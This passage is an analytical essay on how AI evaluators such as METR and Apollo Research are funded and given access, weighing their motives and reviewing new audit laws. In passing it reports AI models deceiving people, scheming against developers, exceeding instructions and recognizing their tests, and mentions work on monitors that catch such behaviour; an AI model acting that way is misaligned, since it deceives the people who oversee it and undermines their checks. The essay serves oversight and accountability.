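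In July, METR outlined how outsiders could investigate an AI's misbehaviour, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. In October it added detailed proposals to developers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It also asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any limits on access.

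Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". But Reuters reported that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in the negotiations that followed, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding that evaluators have control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

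By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly without revealing the redacted material. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier may also publish without approval but see less. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

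UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and that it compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks. But regulators send those examiners under legal authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR and joined voluntarily.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on thezvi's description of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Reuters' account of METR's work at Anthropic. Transluce and Goodfire are research organizations that study how models behave and work internally.

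| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a broader assessment of its monitoring. |
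| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for the use of OpenAI's own researchers |

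OpenAI's terms give its assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with others. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

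OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI told critics that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators and that embedded evaluation has no standards yet.

Some of the doubts concern OpenAI's employees. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. Two told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whichever account is right, employees who saw this happen may be more careful about what they tell an assessor, even during an approved conversation.

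Nobody has settled who should pay for embedded evaluation in the long run. Nonprofits at Anthropic planned to fund the pilots themselves, so METR's donors probably pay for its team there. At METR's highest advertised salary, six people would earn about $3 million a year in total. The adviser's complaint about free testing therefore applies even more to this arrangement than to a one-week test.

Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded work. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, which would seem to rule out Accenture. OpenAI's policy is to offer payment and Apollo's is to charge the market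 price, which suggests that OpenAI pays for Apollo's four months.

### What access terms reveal about motive

Almost any evaluator would accept a week of access to an important unreleased model. If 90% of difficulty-driven evaluators and 95% of opportunity-driven ones would accept, the likelihood ratio for acceptance is about 0.95, so accepting should barely change a reader's view of an evaluator's motives. In this example, a difficulty-driven evaluator would be twice as likely to refuse, but refusals would be rare.

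Disclosing the limits of a test is somewhat more informative, and METR did so for GPT-4, o3 and the Frontier Risk Report. But outsiders mostly hear about the limits of tests that took place, and seldom about access a developer refused. METR warns its staff that confirming they lack access to something can reveal confidential information by exclusion. It also tells them not to comment on developers based on non-public information. METR's silence about a developer therefore doesn't show that METR was satisfied.

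An evaluator can go further and withhold its verdict when it can't reach a reliable one. It is unconfirmed whether Apollo did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or why, so the case shouldn't count as evidence of Apollo's motives. If Apollo had declined because the model recognized its tests, that would suggest it cared more about a valid result than about completing the job. Declining because it ran out of time would reveal much less about its motives. Apollo has continued to assess other new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

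Pressing for better terms is the strongest of these signs, especially if the evaluator started before developers were willing to agree. METR asked for formal access commitments while its tests were still informal pilots, and by January 2025 it argued that testing before release was not enough. Amodei's pledge came 20 months later. An organization that only followed demand would have had less reason to ask for something no developer was offering.

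However, deeper access also makes an evaluator more important, and for Apollo a longer assignment probably means a larger fee. If 60% of difficulty-driven evaluators and 40% of opportunity-driven ones would press for deeper access early and publicly, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 2 for the difficulty explanation would move to 3 to 4, so the opportunity explanation would still be more likely. The ratio can't be much higher, because frightened researchers with an opportunity-driven strategy would also press for proper tests.

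OpenAI's narrow terms may produce better evidence of METR's motives. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment but accepted an assessment of one training run. If OpenAI offers nothing broader next time, METR could decline and explain why, but it would lose access to one of the companies it most wants to watch.

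## Judging government contracts and required audits

Governments don't sell AI models, so an evaluator that works for one has less reason to fear that an unwelcome finding will embarrass its customer. But a government department has its own priorities, and these can influence what an evaluator studies, just as the priorities of donors or developers can. Legislators have also begun to require developers to get audits, which creates paying customers for evaluators.

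### Grants, contracts and state testers

With a grant, the applicant proposes the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for work on reducing the risks from misaligned AI. In its first round, which opened in July 2025, AISI set the field and researchers proposed projects within it. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks revising their plans with a research sponsor, so the funder had some influence even on the details.

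In a contract for specified work, the buyer writes the plan. DSIT, the British science ministry that AISI belongs to, agreed to pay £5 million to Prolific, which recruits people for online studies (DSIT, 2025). Prolific had to supply participants for about 20 studies of how much AI helps people with a task, averaging 200 participants for about four hours each, and for 20 to 40 larger studies of AI's effects on people. The ministry set the number, size and length of the studies before Prolific signed.

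In the third arrangement, the government tests models with its own staff, as AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation do.

A grant is better evidence than a contract of what the recipient wanted to study, because a contract reflects more of what the buyer wanted. Neither label identifies every source of the money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and support from Microsoft and others brought the fund to over £27 million. Up to 21% of an average grant from the fund would therefore come from OpenAI, even though a state body awards it. An evaluator that refuses developers' money would need to ask, before applying, who contributed to the fund.

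### Why the buyer's specification matters

Suppose a ministry invites bids for tests of hacking ability. Among evaluators that already run such tests, perhaps 80% of both the difficulty-driven and the opportunity-driven ones would bid, so a bid from one has a likelihood ratio of 1. Among evaluators that have only studied deception, suppose 10% of the difficulty-driven ones and 30% of the opportunity-driven ones would take up hacking to win the contract. A bid from one of these has a ratio of one third, so a reader who began with even odds would now think it 75% likely that the evaluator was opportunity-driven. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how the same contract can be strong evidence about one organization and no evidence about another.

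A contract may also match an evaluator's past work because the evaluator influenced the buyer. Officials who know little about AI testing read the existing research and talk to the people who did it, and may then ask for more of the same.

A direct award usually suggests that the supplier had the expertise before it got the contract. In January 2024 the ministry paid £267,618 to Gryphon Scientific, an American company, for research to support AISI's programmes. It held no competition because, according to DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), there were technical reasons why no other company could supply the services. If that was true, Gryphon had not changed its business to win the work. But buyers have an incentive to make such claims, because a direct award is quicker than a competition.

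Other British contracts were meant to bring new suppliers into the field. A £2.3 million contract in October 2024 paid for running AISI's fund for buying outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) wanted the fund to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". Two months later the ministry hired the consulting firm Capgemini for £1.875 million. DSIT (2025) explained that AISI was "seeking to stimulate the wider safety research marketplace". An organization that began testing AI in response to this money would be doing what the government hoped, and would be opportunity-driven almost by definition.

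### The known contracts of METR, Apollo and Epoch

METR's contract with the European AI Office pays for help with the office's approach to loss-of-control risks and its technical methods for assessing them. METR says the contract provides "a small part" of its income but doesn't give an amount or a date. METR was working on this subject before the office existed. Its team was testing whether models could copy themselves and keep running in early 2023, and the European Commission set up the office in 2024. METR's work has since moved closer to the contract's wording, as it now also studies whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain them. The contract is unlikely to have caused that shift, because it provides so little of METR's income.

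The contract may also let METR influence what the regulator later asks of developers, which an evaluator would want under either motive.

METR lists AISI among its donors and separately as a partner. That suggests a grant, but METR doesn't state the amount, the subject, or which of AISI's budgets the money came from, so an outsider can't compare METR's work before and after any grant.

Apollo Research's government work is harder to identify. The best lead is a £5 million contract of 1 July 2025 for research and evaluations on the hacking and autonomous abilities of AI models. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) names the winner as Rethink Priorities UK. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was also Apollo's fiscal sponsor, and Apollo asked donors to send their gifts through it. But the notice doesn't mention Apollo, and Rethink Priorities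 does its own research, so the link is not enough to credit Apollo with the contract. If Apollo did do the work, the hacking tests would be a departure from its original focus on deception.

Apollo Research told the same donors that philanthropy also paid for most of its guidance to policymakers, so governments mostly did not pay for this advice. When Apollo became a company, it cited growing demand and described its customers as companies that develop or use AI agents.

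That British contract also shows that many organizations will bid when a government offers enough money. The ministry received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Freedman put the number of evaluation organizations worldwide at a few dozen. Some of the bidders were probably general research or consulting firms. The ministry gave quality 70% of the marks and price 20%, which favours bidders with a record in the subject over those that switch to it at the last minute.

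Epoch AI lists technical consultations for the European AI Office in 2026 and consultations for the British science ministry in 2024/25. It gives no amounts, but since it may leave out work worth less than $30,000, each was probably worth at least that. The word "consultations" is too vague for an outsider to tell whether Epoch had studied the subject before.

Epoch publishes how it chooses such work. It prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially governments, and it asks whether a project will deepen its understanding of AI and whether it can publish the results. It makes exceptions for governments on sensitive topics. These criteria give some reason to think Epoch selects its contracts rather than taking whatever pays, but they are its own description, and it doesn't list the offers it turned down. Because Epoch is neutral on AI progress, it would not be difficulty-driven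 even if its contracts matched its agenda perfectly.

### What motive means for a state institute

AISI is the extreme case for judging motive from funding, because no foundation has offered an evaluator anything like the support it received. The state gave it £100 million to start with, according to AISI's own description as copied by GrantForward, a database of research funding. It also got privileged access to leading companies' models and priority use of computing equipment worth over £1.5 billion.

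The two definitions of motive depend on separating beliefs from money. But ministers both judge how much AI matters and set AISI's budget. If they came to think that alignment was easy, they would probably cut or redirect the money, and an outsider would see both change together.

It helps to judge the motives of ministers and staff separately. We can ask whether ministers would keep paying for tests of dangerous AI if the subject stopped being politically useful, and what staff would study if they had the same budget and could choose their own work. Some staff may have joined because they fear misaligned AI, but they can't turn the institute into something its ministers don't want, so if they disagree with its direction they can only argue internally or leave.

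Senior officials can change a government evaluator's responsibilities, as happened in the United States. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to the House Science Committee (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025, changed its responsibilities and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing and research. It still tests the most advanced American and foreign models. The secretary's order is enough to explain the change, without assuming that the researchers' views on alignment had changed.

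Britain also renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security", but more of the original purpose seems to have survived. In its notice for the October 2024 contract, DSIT gave the institute's mission as minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and in July 2025, after the renaming, it described the mission in almost the same words. The Alignment Project opened later that month, so AISI was still paying for work on misalignment. This is modest evidence that AISI's agenda doesn't change whenever political language does. However, AISI could easily keep its mission statement while changing its work, and the ministers who chose the new name may have wanted the alignment research too.

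*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI and the European AI Office as the main bodies for AI safety and security in their jurisdictions, with overlapping mandates and several shared functions. An evaluator can therefore work for both without changing its subject. This makes its government income less dependent on one set of ministers, and it also lets a group seeking public money take the same proposal to both.

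### Laws that create customers

Illinois passed the first American law that makes frontier developers buy a safety audit. California created rules for auditors without requiring an audit, and six companies promised the White House that they would work with outsiders. The government does not appoint the auditor under any of these arrangements.

| | Is an audit required? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines |
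|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | The developer | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Whether the developer follows the law's safety rules, including its own published framework |
| **California, SB 813 and AB 1405** | No | The company that commissions the audit | Presumably the same company | Internal controls that the company needs in order to comply with state law |
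| **White House accord** | Promised, but not legally required | The company, in practice | Not stated | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier AI safety. It gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict its note-taking.

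The auditor's report must describe the audit method, the developer's internal controls, any serious departures from the rules and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff. But the developer publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it and may redact trade secrets and security information. It must explain the nature of each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

The law doesn't define "financial interest". Holding a developer's stock would surely count, so the law could prevent Epoch AI from auditing any company whose shares it owns. It is less clear whether the term covers a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic. The law also lets a developer keep the same auditor indefinitely, and it doesn't include the random assignment and surprise checks that made auditors more honest in Gujarat.

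Illinois's law went further than any other state's had. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers. Both states require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* classes this as a commitment that developers define for themselves. In Congress, two legislators have circulated a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license and oversee auditors, and large developers would hire them. Developers could therefore still choose their auditors, but only from those with a license.

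California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of their authors, as saying that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company.

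SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations, which must show the state that they have expertise in AI risks. It also gives companies a reason to buy audits that nobody requires. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that if someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A company might pay for an audit mainly to use it as evidence in court. Verification organizations will also have to report each year on funding sources that bear on their independence. Those reports could fill some of the gaps that now stop outsiders from tracing an evaluator's money.

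Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers in the White House accord of 29 September: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings. The accord sets no single testing method, and the companies will meet to agree on standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does leave these questions open.

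### How required audits change the evidence

Outsiders can now infer a little about an evaluator's motives from its acceptance of developer fees, because evaluators can choose whether to live on fees. Once developers must buy audits, an evaluator that wants to do them will usually accept fees, whatever it thinks about alignment. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, the law raises the share accepting fees from 40% to 70% among difficulty-driven evaluators and from 70% to 95% among opportunity-driven ones. The likelihood ratio for acceptance then rises from 0.57 to 0.74, closer to 1, where acceptance would be no evidence of either motive.

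Refusals would become rarer and more informative. In the same example, the share of evaluators that refuse falls from 60% to 30% among difficulty-driven evaluators and from 30% to 5% among opportunity-driven ones. Difficulty-driven evaluators therefore go from being twice as likely to refuse to six times as likely. The Illinois law says that a developer "may compensate" its auditor, so a donor-funded evaluator could apparently do the required audit for free, which would be an unusually clear case.

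An evaluator might also decline these audits because it finds them uninteresting. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and the company's own framework, but doesn't have to test whether the model is dangerous. If METR, which has never claimed to be an auditor, declined this work in 2028, that would be weak evidence of its view of fees unless it had wanted the job.

Accounting and security firms are better prepared for this kind of checking. Desai describes a new product from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Firms that enter AI auditing this way are responding to demand, which is clear without examining their funding.

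The Illinois market may be too small to tempt a well-funded nonprofit. If ten companies qualified and each paid $2 million for its audit, which is only a guess, auditors would earn a total of $20 million a year. METR's donors committed more than three times that in six months. Evaluators willing to work on risks other than catastrophic ones will find more demand. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another new law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. If an evaluator founded to study loss of control started selling those audits, outsiders would have good reason to examine its motives more closely.

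### A procedure for spotting contract-chasing

1. **Work out the contract's share of income.** Divide its yearly value by the organization's yearly income. A £5 million contract spread over two years would supply 38% of the income of an evaluator that had £4 million a year from other sources, which is enough to influence its plans. A contract worth 2% probably isn't, unless the evaluator hopes that a larger one will follow. British award notices give the total value but often not the length, so an outsider may have to ask.
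2. **Compare the subject before and after.** Find the organization's first published work on the subject and check whether it came before the buyer announced an interest. The date of the award is too late, because bidders may have spent months preparing. It also helps to look again once the contract has ended. An evaluator that drops the subject as soon as the money stops was probably there for the money, although it may simply have finished the work.
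3. **Look for work it declined.** The notice for the hacking and autonomy contract gives the number of bids but only the winner's name, and no notice lists the organizations that decided not to bid. The evaluator has to supply this information itself. Published criteria like Epoch's are a partial substitute, especially if the evaluator can name a well-paid offer that failed them.
4. **Check the right to publish.** An organization that measures AI so that the world has proof should be reluctant to sell findings that only a ministry will read. Some secrecy is reasonable, for example when a test shows how to build a weapon. It counts against the difficulty explanation when most of an evaluator's work disappears into private reports and the evaluator doesn't seem to have asked for anything better.

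The second check matters most, and it is most informative when combined with the first. An evaluator that changes its subject for a contract worth a third of its income is probably chasing contracts, while one that does so for a tiny contract may have been moving that way already. Before concluding either, an outsider should check whether the organization had recently changed its published view of the risks, since a new belief about alignment could have led it to the same contract.

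## Weighing the signs together for METR and Apollo Research

Each choice about money is weak evidence on its own, but Bayes' rule lets a reader combine several by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The table does this for METR and Apollo Research, starting from even odds between the two motives. A ratio above 1 favours the difficulty-driven explanation. All the ratios are illustrative judgments, because nobody has counted how often evaluators with either motive make these choices.

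| Sign | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses developer payment | 1.2–1.5 | |
| Charges developers | | 0.7–1.0 |
| Raised venture money | | 0.6–1.0 |
| Works within developers' access terms | 0.8–1.0 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Tests some models without a partner | 1.1–1.5 | |
| Holds a small government contract | 1.0 | |
| Gave board seats to mission directors | | 1.0–1.2 |
| **Product** | 1.06–2.25 | 0.34–1.2 |
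| **Probability of being difficulty-driven** | 51%–69% | 25%–55% |

The two results overlap between 51% and 55%, so under these judgments METR and Apollo could be equally likely to be difficulty-driven. The extremes of each range are unlikely, since one combines all the lowest ratios and the other all the highest. The geometric mean of the extremes, a common midpoint for ratios, gives about 61% for METR and 39% for Apollo.

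The starting odds can matter more than the signs. Using the same four ratios, a sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 3 that METR is difficulty-driven would end with a probability between 26% and 43%, while an admirer who began with odds of 3 to 1 would end between 76% and 87%.

### Checking each ratio

The range for METR's refusal of developer payment is too high. A ratio of 1.5 would make sense if refusing were a real sacrifice, made mostly by difficulty-driven evaluators. But according to METR's *Careers* page, its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies, so refusing no longer costs its staff much in salary, and donors cover the difference. The refusal probably cost METR more in its early years, when it had less money. Fear of AI can also explain a refusal under either motive. A range of 1.0–1.3 seems fairer.

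METR's tests without a partner also deserve less weight. In its list of risk assessments, METR marks every entry after June 2025 as a partnership. It did measure Kimi K2 Thinking, a downloadable Chinese model, in autumn 2025, but the list has no entry for it. Most of METR's recent assessments therefore depend on companies' cooperation, which could mean that METR chooses models based on access or that it thinks the most dangerous models are the unreleased ones. Because the sign is old and ambiguous, a weight of 1.0–1.2 is enough.

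The range for access terms can stay, though the true value is probably near the top. A ratio of 0.8 would mean, for example, that 95% of opportunity-driven evaluators accept such terms but only 76% of difficulty-driven ones do. It is hard to believe that about a quarter of the people who most want to examine an unreleased model would turn down the chance. The row covers only whether the organizations accepted the terms, but both have also pressed for deeper access. That slightly favours the difficulty explanation for both, so it hardly affects the comparison.

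METR's government contract should stay at 1.0, because it is small and pays for work on a subject METR already studied.

Apollo's ratios are easier to defend. If 45% of difficulty-driven evaluators and 60% of opportunity-driven ones would charge developers, the ratio is 0.75, within the range. The low end for venture money reflects Apollo's explanation, which cited market demand first. But Apollo Research also says it had told foundations it might become a company and raised the possibility publicly since 2023. If it planned for this from the start, the decision looks less like a response to the market of 2026, so 1.0 is a reasonable top end.

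The ratio for mission directors applies only when comparing evaluators that have taken investment, since others have little need for such directors. Among these, a difficulty-driven company has somewhat more reason to appoint directors who can put the mission first. But the other directors can outvote them, so investors give up little by allowing the appointments, and a company that only wanted to reassure its critics could make them too. The ratio therefore can't be much above 1.2.

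### When two signs come from one decision

Multiplying ratios is correct only if the signs are independent under each motive, so that knowing one doesn't change how probable the other is. Otherwise the calculation counts part of the evidence twice.

In a hypothetical group of 100 difficulty-driven evaluators and 100 opportunity-driven ones, 40 of the first and 60 of the second charge developers, a ratio of 0.67. Thirty of the first and 50 of the second raise investment, a ratio of 0.6. If investors only back evaluators that already charge fees, the 30 and the 50 have done both, so the ratio for doing both is also 0.6. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly give 0.4. Starting from even odds, that mistake would put the probability of the difficulty explanation at 29% instead of 38%.

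Apollo's fees and investment may be linked in this way, as parts of one decision to live on commercial income. Counting them as one sign, at 0.6 to 1.0, makes the product for Apollo 0.48 to 1.2 and the probability that it is difficulty-driven 32% to 55%. The link is probably only partial, because Apollo's investors paid for monitoring tools, which it could have sold while testing developers' models for free. The low end of the probability should therefore be between 25% and 32%.

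METR has a similar problem in the other direction, because donations let it both refuse fees and test models without a company's request. With the revised ratios, METR's product is 0.8 to 1.56, or 44% to 61%. If the refusal and the tests both come from one decision to stay independent, and count once at 1.0–1.3, the result is 44% to 57%. Most of the apparent difference between METR and Apollo then disappears, though only the way of counting their choices has changed.

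### Beliefs stated before the money came

A belief about alignment is better evidence of an organization's motives if the organization stated it before anyone offered to pay for the resulting work. Beth Barnes was working on alignment before she founded an evaluation organization and before METR received large donations. According to METR's *Beth Barnes* page, at OpenAI she tested code models for misalignment before release and evaluated scalable oversight techniques, which are ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check.

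It is harder to show that her choice of measurement came before the opportunity. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* dates the organization's first informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2022, the year the project began. Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Alignment Research Center, where the project started, in the same year. Fear, access and money were all present at the beginning, so we can't tell the motives apart by which came first.

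Apollo announced its plan to study deception about a month before its first known grant from Open Philanthropy, though it was openly asking for money and may already have been discussing the grant. It said in the announcement that it intended to hire once it had closed its funding gap. Money therefore determined how fast Apollo could grow, but this would be evidence of an opportunity-driven strategy only if donors had also changed what Apollo studied.

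The most useful statement would be a prediction, made before the money arrived, of what would make the organization change course. METR's November 2025 plan comes fairly close, because METR wrote it before its largest fundraising success and outsiders can compare it with what METR did afterwards.

### Well-paid work declined

METR turns down the payment that OpenAI offers its outside assessors, but it still does the testing. An evaluator that also turned down the work would reveal more about what it wants to study. The evaluator in the invented example did this when it refused a contract to test shopping chatbots, but neither METR nor Apollo publishes a list of the offers it has turned down.

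METR's employees also give up potential income. METR competes with AI companies on base salary, but companies like Anthropic also give employees stock, which could be worth far more. A researcher who turns down such an offer to work at METR probably cares about independent work on AI risk. That choice is weaker evidence of whether the researcher would stay if the donors switched to funding alignment research.

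Apollo Research has one refusal on record that may have gone against its own interests. On its list of evaluations, Apollo confirms that it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but gives no reason there. The entry is dated 5 February 2026, 16 days after Apollo announced that it was becoming a company. A new company that cared only about pleasing customers would have been reluctant to decline so soon.

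### Findings published at a cost to access

Apollo's list also shows how hard it is to tell whether refusing an assessment or reporting an unwelcome finding has made an evaluator lose access. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still let it test Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later. After Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6, however, its next four listed evaluations were of models from OpenAI and Meta. METR tested an Anthropic model in September 2026, so Anthropic had not stopped using outside testers. Anthropic may have stopped asking Apollo, Apollo may have stopped accepting, or the list may be incomplete.

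OpenAI accounts for 12 of the 16 entries on the list, so losing its work with OpenAI because of a finding would be Apollo's clearest sacrifice, but this has not happened.

The best evidence in METR's favor is its November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold, which it would cross once AI had doubled the pace of its progress. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring its AI development closely. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, and it gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

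Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, then wrote publicly that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, as thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR was contradicting Anthropic, its host, on an important safety claim while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Yet Anthropic doesn't seem to have minded much. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down, and the finding supported that call. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence. An evaluator loses little by publishing a finding its host accepts, so the report is better evidence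 that METR could publish an inconvenient estimate than of why it measures AI.

An organization that only wanted to sell more tests would also have some reason to avoid criticizing them. Yet Barnes told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that she had a long list of weaknesses in current evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our current policy positions* states that evaluations alone can't assure the safety of an AI system. But Apollo now also sells monitoring, and anyone who thinks tests are not enough is a likely customer for it.

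### What METR did with more money

In November 2025, METR asked for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. Over six months in 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million, almost five times the total it had asked for, although some of the money may be for later years. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes had said before those commitments that the problem was talent rather than money. METR's case is therefore close to a natural test of what an evaluator does when money is no longer the main limit.

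METR mostly did more of what it had planned. The plan covered industry-wide risk assessments, better measures of capability, and research on how well monitoring systems catch dangerous behaviour. METR also intended to start tracking unintended behaviour by models and working on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is aligned well enough to be safe. By the end of the year it had published the Frontier Risk Report, tested monitoring systems inside two companies, and collected incidents in which agents deceived people or exceeded their instructions. In October it reviewed Anthropic's case about misalignment in high-stakes settings.

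The new money also paid for people and infrastructure. METR hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes, a chief operating officer and a nonprofit founder, and made some contractors full-time employees. It released Hawk, a platform for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit uses. In its advertisement for the evaluation team, METR said it wanted to run tests with the scale, speed and reliability that formal regulatory roles would require, but could not yet do so.

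METR moved towards measuring alignment. An earlier advertisement, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, describes an Alignment/Propensity stream meant to determine whether a model that could cause catastrophic harm would be likely to do so. That work could help alignment researchers test whether their methods work. But nothing METR listed from 2026 proposes a new way of training a model to be aligned, so METR did not become an alignment research organization when it could afford to.

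Both motives predict this. A difficulty-driven evaluator would continue measuring as long as it thought the world still lacked proof, and an opportunity-driven one would continue because donors had just committed a large sum to measurement and developers were giving evaluators access. The money made METR richer but didn't change how attractive alignment research was relative to evaluation. METR followed a plan it had published before the money came, which slightly favors the difficulty explanation, since a group led by its donors would have been more likely to change direction. An illustrative ratio would be 1.0–1.2.

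Hiring makes even this inference uncertain. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR in April 2026 as a 30-person nonprofit. In November METR listed 27 technical employees and six in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. It had not grown as fast as its funding. When METR advertised for its alignment stream, the stream had no leader, and METR wanted to find one before hiring other researchers. If METR produced little alignment research, the reason may have been a shortage of staff rather than a lack of interest.

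People with experience in evaluation are also more likely to apply to METR, and its current staff already know how to do that work. METR could therefore continue evaluating models because of who is available to work there, rather than because of its beliefs about alignment or in response to funding, access or demand.

METR has plenty of money but few staff, so how it assigns people is more informative than how it spends. In October six employees were working inside Anthropic, about a sixth of the staff if METR still had around 35 people. They could have studied downloadable models or tried to develop alignment methods instead. METR evidently valued deep access more, but a reader who believes that the greatest dangers arise inside AI companies would expect a difficulty-driven evaluator to make the same choice.

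### What Apollo did after raising investment

Apollo's behaviour in 2026 is more surprising, given its fees and investors. In January it cited growing demand for its research and evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that it had since shifted its research from testing models for scheming to studying how scheming arises, and that evaluations had become its "second priority". Apollo said it made the change because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It expected future models to be much harder to align than current ones, and wanted to know whether longer training by trial and error makes misalignment worse.

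This resembles the difficulty-driven pattern, in which a view about alignment determines the work. Developers were paying for evaluations, so a company that followed its customers would probably have kept evaluations as its main priority. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* describes how, by December, Apollo was trying to identify which training pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that people could address the cause. This work is closer to alignment research than anything METR added.

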